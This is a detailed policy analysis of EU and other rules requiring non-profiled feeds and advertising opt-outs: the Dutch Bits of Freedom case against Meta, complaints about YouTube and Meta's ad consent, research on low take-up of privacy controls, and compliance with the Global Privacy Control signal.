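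Meta had two weeks to make users' choices last and to put the non-profiled option within easy reach on the screens that had failed. It would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The judge refused some requests, including one for a "Profiled" label on the screens concerned. The label would have shown users which kind of feed they were looking at, whereas a switch mainly helps those who already know there are two kinds.

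Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply. This inference is weak because litigants often argue in the alternative, but the timetable does count against Meta. By late October it was asking for time until 31 January 2026. On 28 October, the day before the election that had made the case urgent, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) gave it until 31 December. The court accepted that the changes affected the core of both systems and needed testing as well as approval by Apple and Google. It thought a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry more risk.

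Meta introduced the new design on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. According to Bits of Freedom's *Finally the ability to choose on Instagram and Facebook* (2026), Dutch users can now pick "For you" or "Following" when they open either app. The apps keep that choice when users read their messages or restart the app, and the same applies to Reels and comments.

About 4% of users still had the old design, and Meta said they would have to wait until mid-March while it fixed faults. If the share was the same on both services, that was roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) called this a small percentage but a significant number of people, and gave more weight to their interest in an immediate remedy than to Meta's wish for more time.

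In the appeal reported in Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), the judges mainly decided whether the matter was urgent and how large the penalty should be. Before the hearing, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding but said it would contest it in full proceedings. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original penalty limit after 50 days, which the judges considered too weak an incentive. They doubled the limit to €10 million, although Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta took in about $164 billion in 2024, so the new maximum is less than an hour's revenue.

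Bits of Freedom lost on two points that affect how visible the alternative is. On iPhones, and in Instagram's comments, users reach the other version through a small "v" beside "For you". Bits of Freedom argued that many people would not realise this, but the Court of Appeal found it plausible that users recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu, which a simple user test could have checked. The court also declined to consider the functions missing from the chronological feed, because Bits of Freedom had made no specific demand about them. No court has therefore decided how much worse a non-profiled feed may be than the personalised one.

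Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of repeated testing to check Meta's compliance, with help from users and technical experts. Meta released the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen to see which worked better. A tester who saw the old design could not tell whether it was a fault, an experiment or a failure to comply. By August 2026 Meta seemed to be following every order, but the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time, which determines whether it owes any of the penalty.

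Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where it was still pending in late August 2026. That court reviews only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent for Articles 27 and 38 throughout the EU. This seems optimistic, since Meta's remaining objections on appeal concerned urgency and the two-week deadline. A court is more likely to settle what the two articles mean in the full proceedings that Meta announced. A Supreme Court ruling for Meta could have a more immediate effect, because Meta could then restore the old design for Dutch users.

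Meta's broader objection is that national courts should not decide such questions. After the first ruling, a spokesperson told reporters that the issue belonged with the Commission and that cases like this "threaten the digital single market", according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Fabbri rejects the legal argument because private lawsuits are one way to enforce the DSA. Meta does describe a real problem, though. People on either side of the Dutch-Belgian border use the same app under the same EU law, but only those on the Dutch side can keep a chronological feed. The Commission could remove the difference by setting out what Article 27(3) requires, but it has not done so.

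### Complaints in Ireland and Belgium

The Dutch case grew out of a complaint that Bits of Freedom and three other organisations made in April 2025 to the media regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, on behalf of a user living there. Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF's *Complaint against Meta Platforms* compares both apps in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. In the last eight months of that period, the only change the testers found was that Facebook had moved its "Feeds" button from the bottom of a menu to the top. The complaint acknowledges that the DSA does not explicitly give users a right to make the non-profiled feed their default. It derives that right from the rule on easy access and the ban on dark patterns, much as the Dutch judge did six months later.

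EDRi's March 2026 complaint about YouTube is a harder case because YouTube has no switch for recommendations themselves. Users have to pause their watch history instead, which takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. YouTube doesn't mention on any of these screens that pausing leads to recommendations without profiling, but on one it warns that pausing may limit personalised features in other Google services. Afterwards the home page is blank except for an invitation to turn the history back on, which takes two clicks.

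EDRi argues that the blank page breaks Article 38, since YouTube must offer a non-profiled option for each recommender system and the home page has none. Google could answer that a page without recommendations involves no profiling, but the article requires an *option* for the recommender, and an empty page recommends nothing. YouTube could easily fill the page, for example with the day's most watched videos. EDRi also demands that YouTube separate watch history from recommendations. Someone may want a list of what she has watched, so that she can find a video again, without letting YouTube use it to choose the next one.

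The Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, was still collecting basic evidence on these controls when the Dutch case began. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a non-profiled one. In July 2026, in its own case against Meta, it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram are addictive by design, partly because, according to Fabbri, highly personalised recommendations feed the urge to keep scrolling. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reported that Meta would have to change key features of both services or face a fine that could run into billions of euros. If the Commission confirms its view, it could require changes that protect people who never use these controls.

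### Meta's choice of advertisements

The chronological feed changes which posts people see, but a different law, the DMA, governs the advertisements between them. Its consent rule also covers data that Meta gets from other companies and uses for advertising. People who refuse consent must get a less personalised but equivalent service. The rule builds on a 2019 decision by the German competition authority that barred Meta from combining data from different sources without consent.

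Meta first responded in November 2023 with what critics call "pay or consent". Users could accept personalised advertisements or pay for a version without any, initially €9.99 a month on the web. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, traces what followed. BEUC and 19 of its members complained to consumer authorities within weeks. In November 2024 Meta added a free third option with "less personalised" advertisements, which it said it would choose using what a person was viewing at the time and their age, gender, location and reactions to advertisements. In April 2025 the Commission found that the original two-way choice had broken the DMA and fined Meta €200 million, but postponed its decision on the three-way version. Meta made small changes in June 2025 and, under the threat of further daily penalties, promised a new design for January 2026.

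The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described Meta's new design as an effective choice between sharing all one's data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation. When BEUC tested the design on an Android phone in late January 2026, however, the first screen still asked users to choose between paying for no advertisements and using the service free with them. Only those who picked the free version were then asked to choose between personalised and less personalised advertising.

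BEUC did find some improvement. Meta has removed a screen from the 2024 version that told users they were "all set" after the first question, before they reached the choice about personalisation. BEUC thinks it highly likely that most people stopped at that screen, but it had no figures to confirm this. However, it believes the new version starts from whichever setting the user already had. For anyone who stopped at "all set", that would be personalised advertising, so the earlier design would still affect their setting.

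The wording also favours Meta. The company describes the benefits of personalised advertisements but does not mention how it tracks people to produce them. It tells people that if they choose the other option, their advertisements will be less related to their interests and their browsing "may be paused by ad breaks".

The ad breaks are the most serious problem because, under the DMA's preamble, the less personalised service must not be of lower quality unless the missing data directly causes the difference. BEUC argues that missing data does not force a company to interrupt people's browsing. Meta could reply that untargeted advertisements earn less, so it has to show them more insistently. But if lost revenue counted as a direct result of missing data, companies could justify almost any drop in quality, so BEUC's reading is better. The Commission has welcomed the new design without declaring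 it lawful. Meta says its offer goes beyond what EU law requires, as it also said when it introduced the less personalised option in 2024.

The Commission also said it would ask Meta and others for evidence on how many people take up the new option. Neither its announcement nor BEUC's analysis gives a figure. Most people in noyb's survey chose advertising without tracking, but that option had no ad breaks and appeared beside the others. Meta's ad breaks and the order of its screens would also affect take-up, so a low figure would not show that people prefer tracking.

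Ines would want to know how her advertisements change when Meta stops using her interests, but the ad breaks spoil that comparison. If she switches, her advertisements become more intrusive as well as different, so she may find the whole experience worse for a reason that has nothing to do with her profile. The setting covers only advertising, so it does not change her feed. To see both her advertisements and her feed without profiling, she would need to find two switches, each under a different law.

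The third option is to pay, which one would expect to reduce the data Meta collects, since there are no more advertisements to target. Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) tested this with access requests in *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* Two of them opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X in the EU and requested their data three times: before subscribing, three weeks into a one-month subscription, and a week after it ended. They sorted the 365 files in these archives into files that serve only advertising, files unrelated to it, and files that could serve both advertising and other purposes.

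| Platform | Files only for advertising | Removed during the subscription | Files for advertising and other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 7 | 4 | 51 |
| Facebook | 12 | 5 | 137 |
| X | 6 | 0 | 42 |

Meta deleted files including the lists of advertisements the user had viewed or clicked. Some of the files it kept were harmless, such as the record of the subscription. But both of its services also kept the advertising categories they had already inferred about the user, though they added no new ones. X continued to record when the user installed or logged in to certain mobile apps, in a file meant for measuring advertising. It also kept paying accounts in the audiences it offered to advertisers, even though advertisers could not reach those accounts.

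The study covered only two accounts, and the archives contain only what the companies chose to disclose, so it is more likely to have missed data than to have found too much. Paying removes the advertisements but not the profile behind the feed, and the largest group of files, those that could serve both advertising and personalised content, did not shrink on any platform.

The researchers also surveyed 255 people in the EU, about a third of them legal professionals and another third technical professionals. Of these, 69% thought a platform should collect less data about paying users, but only 17% thought it would. For 34%, unchanged data collection would influence the decision to subscribe, and many of them said the subscription would then not be worth the money. People who subscribe for privacy get only part of what they pay Meta for.

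### China's off switch

China's off switch predates the DSA's rules for the largest platforms by a year and a half. Under Article 17 of the Chinese provisions, providers must offer either untargeted results or a convenient switch that stops recommendations at once. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a similar rule for marketing, so users must have a way to avoid personalisation in both feeds and advertisements.

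The Chinese rule applies even to small news apps and shops, whereas Article 38 covers only the largest platforms. In the EU, neither the cookery site nor Fnac's own shop has to offer Ines recipes or product suggestions chosen without profiling, although both may need her consent before profiling her. Chinese users can also delete the tags that describe them, which Article 38 does not provide for. Someone labelled as a new parent could remove that label and keep the rest of her recommendations.

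European law requires more than Chinese law once users switch personalisation off. A Chinese provider that offers only the switch can stop recommending, much as YouTube empties its home page, and leave users with no alternative. Article 38 of the DSA requires a recommender that works without profiling. Article 27(3) is also more precise about where the control must be than the Chinese rule, which says "convenient", so the Dutch judge could go through Meta's apps screen by screen. Neither text explicitly says that a user's choice must last. The Dutch judge inferred this from the DSA's reference to a "preferred option", since a preference should not disappear overnight.

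### What happens when personalisation stops

A user who turns profiling off can compare only what she herself sees before and after. Two older experiments turned it off for large, randomly chosen groups and compared them with people who kept it, which shows more reliably what personal data contributes.

One experiment took place on Alibaba, China's largest online marketplace, before the Chinese rules existed. For *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2024), Tianshu Sun and colleagues worked with the company to simulate a legal ban on using personal data. For 555,800 randomly chosen customers, the home page recommender used no data about the individual. It recommended a narrower range of products, concentrated on those that sell well in general. These customers clicked on recommendations about three quarters less often than the comparison group, and their purchases from recommendations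 were about four fifths lower. Small sellers of unusual goods lost the most because the recommender favoured general best-sellers.

These effects are large, but they are an upper limit on the effect of an off switch. Customers who found nothing on the home page could still search, so sales on the whole site would have fallen by less. Alibaba had also spent years refining the personalised system and had little reason to perfect a version without personal data. The researchers imposed the change on randomly chosen customers, whereas people who turn personalisation off themselves probably include many who found the recommendations useless or unpleasant, and their purchases would drop less.

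The other experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to study 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). For three months from late September, a random half of each group saw posts newest first, while the rest kept the standard feed.

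People with the chronological feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than those with the standard one, and they liked and commented less. Less time means fewer advertisements, which gives platforms a commercial reason to make the switch hard to find. On both services, people with the chronological feed saw more political posts and more posts from sources that researchers had rated untrustworthy. On Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, though from a low level. Uncivil posts became rarer there, and posts from politically moderate friends became more common.

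After three months the researchers found no significant differences in political polarisation, knowledge of politics or other attitudes. This gives no support to the idea that individuals change their politics when they change their feed, but it does not refute the argument in the Dutch case that personalised feeds endanger elections. Three months is short, the chronological group was surrounded by people who still had the standard feed, and an effect on public debate as a whole would not show up as a difference between the two groups. The Dutch judge based the ruling on people's freedom to choose how they get information, so it did not depend on feeds changing individuals' politics.

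The comparison with the standard feed has another weakness, which Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024. During part of the study, Meta had emergency measures in place around the election to limit misinformation in the standard feed. That feed therefore contained less misinformation than usual, which may make the chronological feed look worse by comparison than it would in an ordinary month. Users who compare the two feeds today have a similar problem, because Meta can change the personalised feed at any time and what they learn may soon be out of date.

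## Why few people use the controls, and why working ones arrive late

Far more people say they want less personalisation than use the controls that reduce it. In spring 2024, YouGov asked 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland about a proposal to stop social media companies profiling users by default. People v. Big Tech (2024), the network of campaign groups that commissioned the poll, reported that 61% were in favour and 9% against.

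The best record of what people do comes from an older American study. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single showings of an ad) came from people who had opted out through AdChoices, the advertising industry's own opt-out scheme.

### What the two figures measure

The poll's wording made it easy to agree with the proposal. It described profiling as platforms monitoring what people read, watch and do across the internet, and then choosing content "to keep you longer on the platform". The proposal would replace this with feeds based on what users decide they want to see. People v. Big Tech, which wanted the EU to adopt the proposal, mentions no drawback, such as a duller feed, in its account of the question.

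The 61% also gives each country equal weight, so Ireland counts as much as Germany, which has more than 15 times as many people. Support in Ireland was 77%, so the average for the other two countries must have been about 53%. That is still a majority, but respondents were judging a rule that would apply to everyone without any effort, and many of them might never look for a switch themselves.

Opting out through AdChoices takes a good deal of effort. The American advertising industry launched the program in 2010 as a form of self-regulation, partly because of pressure from the FTC, according to *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*. Members put a small blue icon on advertisements targeted using people's browsing. The icon leads to an explanation and a website where visitors can opt out of individual companies, as *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy*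 describes.

The website records the refusal in a cookie, so if Ines opted out on her phone, the choice would not apply on her laptop, and clearing her cookies would delete her refusal along with the trackers. Apps needed a separate tool, according to AdExchanger's *The State of Opt-Outs*, which also warned that people who opted out would probably still see some behaviourally targeted advertisements.

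Johnson and colleagues took their figure from an ad exchange's transaction records, so it reflects behaviour, but it is a share of impressions rather than of people. The records count someone who opted out and later cleared her cookies as someone who never opted out, and people who block advertisements may not appear at all. Both habits are probably more common among the technically skilled, who were also more likely to opt out. But even if the share of people who opted out were ten times the share of impressions, it would be only 2.3%. Results were broadly similar in the EU and Canada, where the industry introduced AdChoices later.

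Most newer figures are self-reported. In the Digital Advertising Alliance's *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026), 85% of 1,003 American adults said they recognised the icon and 67% said they had clicked on it. Asked what it does, 58% picked the right answer from three options, and the two wrong answers got 21% each. If everyone who didn't know guessed at random, another 21% guessed right, so about 37% knew. The alliance runs the scheme, so it has an interest in high figures. Nearly a quarter of respondents claimed to click the icon regularly, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier opt-out figure of 0.23%, even allowing for the years between the studies and for people who click without opting out.

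In Britain, 26% of people say they use the controls that reduce sensitive content in their feeds, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*, written with the media regulator Ofcom. These controls filter out potentially harmful material but do not turn off profiling.

Figures for the EU's non-profiled feeds are harder to find. The risk assessments and audits that the DSA requires would be a natural place for them, but Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that both noticeably lacked specific metrics. Meta has been just as vague about the choice of advertisements it offers users in Europe. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Susan Li, told analysts that the new design of this choice would reduce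 revenue more in the second quarter than in the first because it had been introduced gradually during the first. She did not say how many people had chosen less personalised advertisements.

### Four steps that multiply

To benefit from a control, a user has to know it exists, find it and want to use it, and her choice has to stay on afterwards. If each share counts only the people who got through the step before, take-up is the product of all four:

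take-up = know × find × want × stays on

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of a social network's users know about a switch that turns off profiling, 40% of those can find it, 30% of those want to use it, and 50% of those who use it still have profiling off a month later. Of 1,000 users, 500 know about the switch, 200 find it, 60 use it, and 30, or 3%, still have profiling off after a month.

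If the company put the switch at the top of the feed, so that everyone who knew about it could find it, take-up would rise to 7.5%. If the choice also lasted, take-up would be 15%. If the company also told every user about the switch, take-up would reach 30%, which is the share of people who want it. A company could cite the original 3% as evidence that 97% of its users prefer profiling, although in this example only 70% do.

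In *Navigating Social Media Privacy*, Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025) measured the first three steps by surveying 541 people between November 2024 and January 2025, each about one of six platforms. The researchers showed participants screenshots of privacy settings and asked whether they had ever seen them. They then told participants the default for each setting and asked whether they would prefer more or less privacy. Participants then spent about two minutes looking for each setting in the app. The table covers the setting for personalised advertisements, which all six platforms leave on by default.

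| Platform | Taps to reach it | Had seen it | Did not find it hard to locate | Wanted more privacy than the default | Product of the three shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5 | 59% | 27% | 80% | 13% |
| Instagram | 5 | 46% | 23% | 64% | 7% |
| X | 4 | 65% | 65% | 73% | 31% |
| LinkedIn | 4 | 33% | 42% | 70% | 10% |
| TikTok | 3 | 54% | 67% | 62% | 22% |
| Snapchat | 3 | 63% | 62% | 68% | 27% |

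The last column is a rough estimate that multiplies three shares from the study as if they were independent. But participants who had seen fewer settings found them harder to locate and wanted more privacy. The people who most want a control are therefore less likely to reach it, which makes real take-up lower than the estimate. Some people who rated a setting as hard to find did find it, which has the opposite effect.

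Even the lowest product is about 30 times the AdChoices figure. The fourth step, which the study did not measure, explains some of the difference. Participants also received $3 and knew there was something to find, whereas Ines would have to think of looking for the setting herself after opening the app to see her friends' photographs.

Awareness seems to be improving. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, which Charnsethikul and colleagues cite, 74% of American Facebook users did not know about its page of advertising interests, compared with 41% who had never seen the ad setting in the newer study. Some of the difference may come from the screenshots, which jog people's memories. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 people whether 35 Facebook settings existed, 11 of them invented. Half did no better than chance,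 and most thought there were no settings for personalised advertisements. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident but no more accurate.

Hsu and colleagues also watched 36 people search for six settings on their own accounts. Nine people chose the wrong setting when asked to turn off advertisements based on their profile information. Four of them turned off advertisements based on data from Facebook's "partners", and another turned off facial recognition. People who make this mistake believe they have opted out and have no reason to keep looking. Facebook redesigned its notification page during the study, and the average time people took to turn off message sounds rose from 34 to 73 seconds.

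Outside the big platforms, controls are no easier to use. In *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites*, Habib, Zou and colleagues (2019) found an opt-out on nearly 90% of the sites whose privacy policies mentioned marketing e-mails or targeted advertising. But sites put these choices in different places, and some links led to pages with no opt-out. More than 80% of the policies omitted important details, such as whether opting out of targeted advertising would stop all tracking.

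Demand for a non-profiled feed depends partly on the alternatives. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) steered their recommendations through their own behaviour, such as lingering on posts they liked. They seldom opened the page showing only the accounts they followed, because those posts already appeared in their main feed. Twelve said they had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. One of them, whose feed had filled with videos about AI, stayed away for a while and saw fewer such videos when he came back. These users want better personalisation, which a switch that only turns it off does not provide.

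Others want the settings once they see them. When Hsu and colleagues took their 36 participants on a guided tour of Facebook's feed settings, 94% changed at least one. The tour also covered notification and language settings, so the result is better evidence of people's willingness to use settings in general than of their view of profiling.

Choices also have to last. Before the Dutch ruling, Facebook and Instagram returned to the personalised feed whenever users reopened the app, and an older version of Facebook's feed did something similar. Hsu and colleagues cite a study in which people who had chosen to see the newest posts first did not know that Facebook would later undo the choice. If a choice lasts only until the app closes, a daily count of people using the other feed includes only those who switched that day.

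### Friction, resignation or weak concern

Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behaviour the privacy paradox. In *Nobody should control the end user*, Athar, Gosain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 428 Indian internet users, mostly well educated. Although 82% described themselves as privacy-conscious, many of them did not take steps such as rejecting cookies. Nearly half of respondents reported difficulty finding or using the "reject" option, so the banners account for some of the apparent indifference.

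The evidence is strongest for defaults and friction, because the American banner experiment varied them at random. Roughly seven in ten people gave up their preferred answer when it took a few extra seconds to reach. Opting out of advertising takes much longer because, as Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, networks such as Google and Criteo each have their own opt-out. If obstacles are the main problem, people who opt out should be unusually good with technology, and in the AdChoices data they were. This is not conclusive, because people who understand tracking may also mind it more.

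Others may want control but think it is useless to try. In a 2019 article, the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow called this "digital resignation" and argued that companies encourage it, for example with confusing privacy policies. Two participants in Hsu and colleagues' study refused to look for a setting because they were sure it did not exist. One explained that "the Zuck wants money and ads are how he does it". Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* found that in 2018 many American users also felt that ordinary people had little control over what appeared in their feed, and that many had never tried to influence it.

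Distrust probably adds to this. A poll published in December 2026 found that most Europeans do not trust large technology companies with their data (Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026)), and people who distrust a company have little reason to believe its off switch works. Their doubt may be partly justified. When Snapchat introduced its opt-out from personalised content in 2023, Social Media Today pointed out that Snapchat would still track the data and only the recommendations would change.

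People may also care less about privacy than they tell pollsters. It is easy to call oneself privacy-conscious, and the wording of the YouGov question invited agreement. But weak concern cannot be the whole explanation, since more than half of users refuse tracking when Apple's phones ask them about it. Apple's wording encourages refusal, so fewer people would object to a neutral question, but any plausible estimate would still be much closer to Apple's figure than to 0.23%.

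Finally, a person can care a lot about privacy and still reasonably decide that one refusal is not worth the trouble. Suppose the cookery site shares data with 200 firms, and each opt-out takes Ines 30 seconds. Opting out of them all would take her 100 minutes, and if she stopped after the first, the other 199 would still have her data. She may decide not to bother even if, unlike a resigned user, she believes that every opt-out works.

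The benefit of a feed control can also be hard to notice. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They also found that using existing social media controls made little difference to satisfaction. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on fake controls with 762 people and found a much smaller effect, so merely having a control may add little satisfaction too.

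A platform could test which explanation matters most by giving randomly chosen groups of users different designs. One group would get a single prompt with two equally prominent buttons, and their choice would last. If friction is the main obstacle, take-up should rise sharply in this group. If resignation is the main obstacle, the prompt alone should have little effect, but a week's trial of the non-profiled feed, with independent confirmation that the switch works, should raise take-up much more. If people think one refusal makes too little difference, take-up should rise most when a single answer covers many companies.

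Another group would start with profiling off and an equally easy way to turn it on. If people's concern is weak because they like personalisation, many in this group should turn it on. If most leave it off, and most users who start with profiling on leave it on, then the default decides the outcome and both groups' behaviour is weak evidence of what people want.

The Dutch ruling has unintentionally created part of this test. Comparing use of Meta's chronological feeds in the Netherlands and Belgium, before and after January 2026, would show how much take-up depends on whether people can find the control and whether it stays on. Meta has these figures, and the Commission could ask for them.

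### From rule to working control

Even users who know and care about a control can't use it until a company provides it. The table shows how long companies took to do so after the rules began to apply.

| Rule, and when it began to apply | Company and control | When it arrived | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR standard of consent, May 2018 | Google: refusing advertising cookies as easy as accepting them when creating an account | October 2023 | 5 years 5 months |
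| DSA option without profiling, August 2023 | Snapchat: opt-out from personalised content | August 2023 | None |
| DSA option without profiling, August 2023 | YouTube: home page recommendations without profiling | Not by February 2026 | At least 2 years 6 months |
| DSA easy and lasting choice of feed, August 2023 | Facebook and Instagram, Netherlands | January 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| The same | Facebook and Instagram, rest of the EU | Not by August 2026 | At least 3 years |
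| DMA consent for combining data, March 2024 | Meta: redesigned choice of less personalised advertisements | January 2026 | 1 year 10 months |

Some of these dates understate the companies' delays. CNIL found that Google's consent was still invalid after October 2023, and BEUC objects to the ad breaks in Meta's latest design. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that Article 38 of the DSA covers advertisements, because software that selects them is a recommender system. If they are right, Meta should have offered advertisements without profiling from August 2023, seven months before the DMA's rule applied to it.

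Most of the rows come from disputes that reached a court or a regulator, so the delays are longer than average. Snap (2023) announced its opt-out two days before the deadline, which shows that delay was not inevitable, although Snap had the simpler task of adding one setting for two sections of its app. Meta already had chronological feeds and needed to make them easy to find and keep. It said this would take six to twelve months, but it did most of the work in three months.

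Vague rules explain part of the delay. The DSA requires easy access to the control but doesn't set a maximum number of taps or specify how long a choice must last, so a company can start with the design that costs it least and wait for someone to object. Fabbri suggests that the Commission has not been more specific because platforms could easily challenge its view of a lawful feed on technical grounds, so it may prefer to wait and see how platforms change their designs. Fabbri also mentions pressure from the Trump administration but doubts that this is a sufficient explanation, since the Commission has fined Apple and Meta under the DMA.

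In the Dutch case, suing was quicker than waiting. Bits of Freedom went to court about two years into the wait, and most Dutch users had the new design about four months later. But someone has to pay for a lawsuit, and the ruling changed the apps in only one country. Companies can also use the courts to delay a final ruling. In April 2026, Li told analysts that Meta would continue its appeal against the Commission's DMA decision.

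There are few regulators, and each covers only part of the problem. Meta's "pay or consent" screen raised questions under consumer law, data protection law and the DMA. After the first complaint to consumer authorities, several BEUC members complained to data protection authorities in February 2024, while BEUC took its concerns about the DMA to the Commission, according to BEUC's *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026). The Commission's decision came 17 months after Meta introduced the screen. For most of that time, users who did not want to pay had to accept personalised advertisements.

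Companies also lose money when people opt out. Johnson and colleagues found that advertisements shown to people who had opted out earned 52% less than comparable ones, a loss of about $8.58 for each American who opted out. If 0.23% of users opted out, an advertising business would lose about 0.12% of its revenue (0.52 × 0.23%). If 30% did, the share in the invented example who wanted the switch, it would lose nearly 16%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because advertisers might pay more to reach the remaining profiled users. Meta (2025) nevertheless warned investors that further changes to its less personalised advertisements could have "a significant negative impact on our European revenue".

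A company therefore loses almost no money on a control that hardly anyone uses, but it could lose a lot on one that is easy to find and stays on. Instagram has offered chronological feeds since March 2022, before the DSA required them, but Meta went to court over an order to make them easy to reach and to let users keep their choice.

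## One choice for many sites and apps

Instead of refusing 200 firms one at a time, Ines could refuse once by setting an opt-out signal in her browser, which would repeat the refusal to every site she visited. The signal works only if each site detects and obeys it, and the advertising industry largely ignored the first such signal that browsers widely offered.

### From Do Not Track to Global Privacy Control

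When a browser requests a page, it also sends a few lines of information, such as the user's preferred languages. An opt-out signal is one more of these lines. In Global Privacy Control (GPC), the main signal in use today, the line reads "Sec-GPC: 1". Ines's browser would send this line with its requests for the bread recipe and for other firms' code on the page, so every firm would receive her refusal before it could set a cookie. Scripts on the page can also look up the setting directly, which is quicker. Speed matters because the advertising auction runs while the page loads.

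The site then has to hold back the trackers and pass her choice on to advertising firms in the formats they use. Some data never goes through her browser. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* that a site can report visits to Meta from its own server. Unless the site checks for the signal first, Meta will process her data without knowing that she refused.

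The earlier signal, Do Not Track, dates from 2009. Every major browser eventually offered it, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, but no law required websites to obey it. A 2013 amendment to Californian law only required them to disclose how they responded, so a site could comply by saying that it did not respond to the signal. The standard also let companies decide what "tracking" meant. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, advertisers objected that it no longer expressed the user's preference. Browser makers have since been removing Do Not Track, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, points its users to GPC.

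Several US states require businesses to treat GPC as a valid opt-out. California has done so since January 2021, followed by Colorado in July 2024, Connecticut in January 2025, New Jersey in July 2025 and Oregon in January 2026. Some lists of states are longer because they include laws that recognise opt-out signals in general. In *Global Privacy Control and Hybrid Consent Modes*, Khoshbakht counts twelve.

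The signal is a request that a site not sell or share the user's data, or use her activity elsewhere to target advertisements. California defines selling broadly, so a site that gives visitors' network addresses to an analytics firm in return for free statistics is selling data. But the signal does not cover how a site uses its own records. The cookery site could comply fully and still choose recipes for Ines from everything she has read there. GPC's developers intended this limit, and they originally called the signal a "Signal of a Preference for One Controller".

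### How well it works in California

About 388,000 websites declared support for GPC in April 2026, and W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026), a review by the body that sets web standards, reported more than 385,000 in August. A site declares support by publishing a small file, which does not prove that it obeys the signal. Amazon disclosed that it received about 349.5 million requests in 2025 to opt out of advertising based on activity elsewhere, most of them from visits with GPC already on. One person may account for hundreds of these requests. Even so, the total suggests far more use than the industry's AdChoices scheme ever had, probably because some browsers, such as Brave and DuckDuckGo, send the signal by default.

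Most people use other browsers. In mid-2026 Chrome, Safari and Edge still had no built-in setting, according to Khoshbakht, so their users had to install an extension. From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require every company that makes a browser to include the setting, but not to switch it on. The law therefore helps people who know about the signal and want it, but does little for those who have never heard of it. If browser makers add the setting for everyone, not only Californians, Ines will have it too.

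Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, in *Websites’ Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, measured how many sites obey the signal. Between December 2023 and April 2024 their crawler visited 11,708 sites three times with the signal on and read four kinds of record in which a site can note that a visitor has opted out. Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and kept at least one of these records, between 43% and 45% recorded the opt-out in every one they kept. An earlier study found 12% in August 2022, but it chose its sites differently, so the real improvement may be smaller.

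Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data kept any of these records. If 44% of that third obeyed, about 15% of the total (0.33 × 0.44) demonstrably honoured the signal. The others may have obeyed in ways the crawler could not detect. Many of the inconsistent results came from a few large publishers that use the same set-up on all their sites, so Hausladen and colleagues recommend that regulators start with them.

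A more recent audit by the firm webXray looked for tracking itself. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian address. Despite the signal, Google continued to track visitors in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. According to webXray, Meta's code does not check for the signal.

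These percentages overstate how often the companies broke the law. California forbids selling and sharing data after an opt-out, but not every cookie is used for those purposes. Microsoft said some of its cookies were necessary for its services to operate, and Google said the audit misunderstood its products. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that webXray sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations. A company may also process a refusal on its own servers, where no crawler can see it. In December 2024 Facebook told a visitor whose browser sent the GPC signal that a "universal opt-out control" had changed an ad setting, so Meta registers the signal in at least some places. But outsiders cannot verify what happens on a company's servers, so when a tracker still sets its cookie after a refusal, users have only the company's word that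 it respected their choice.

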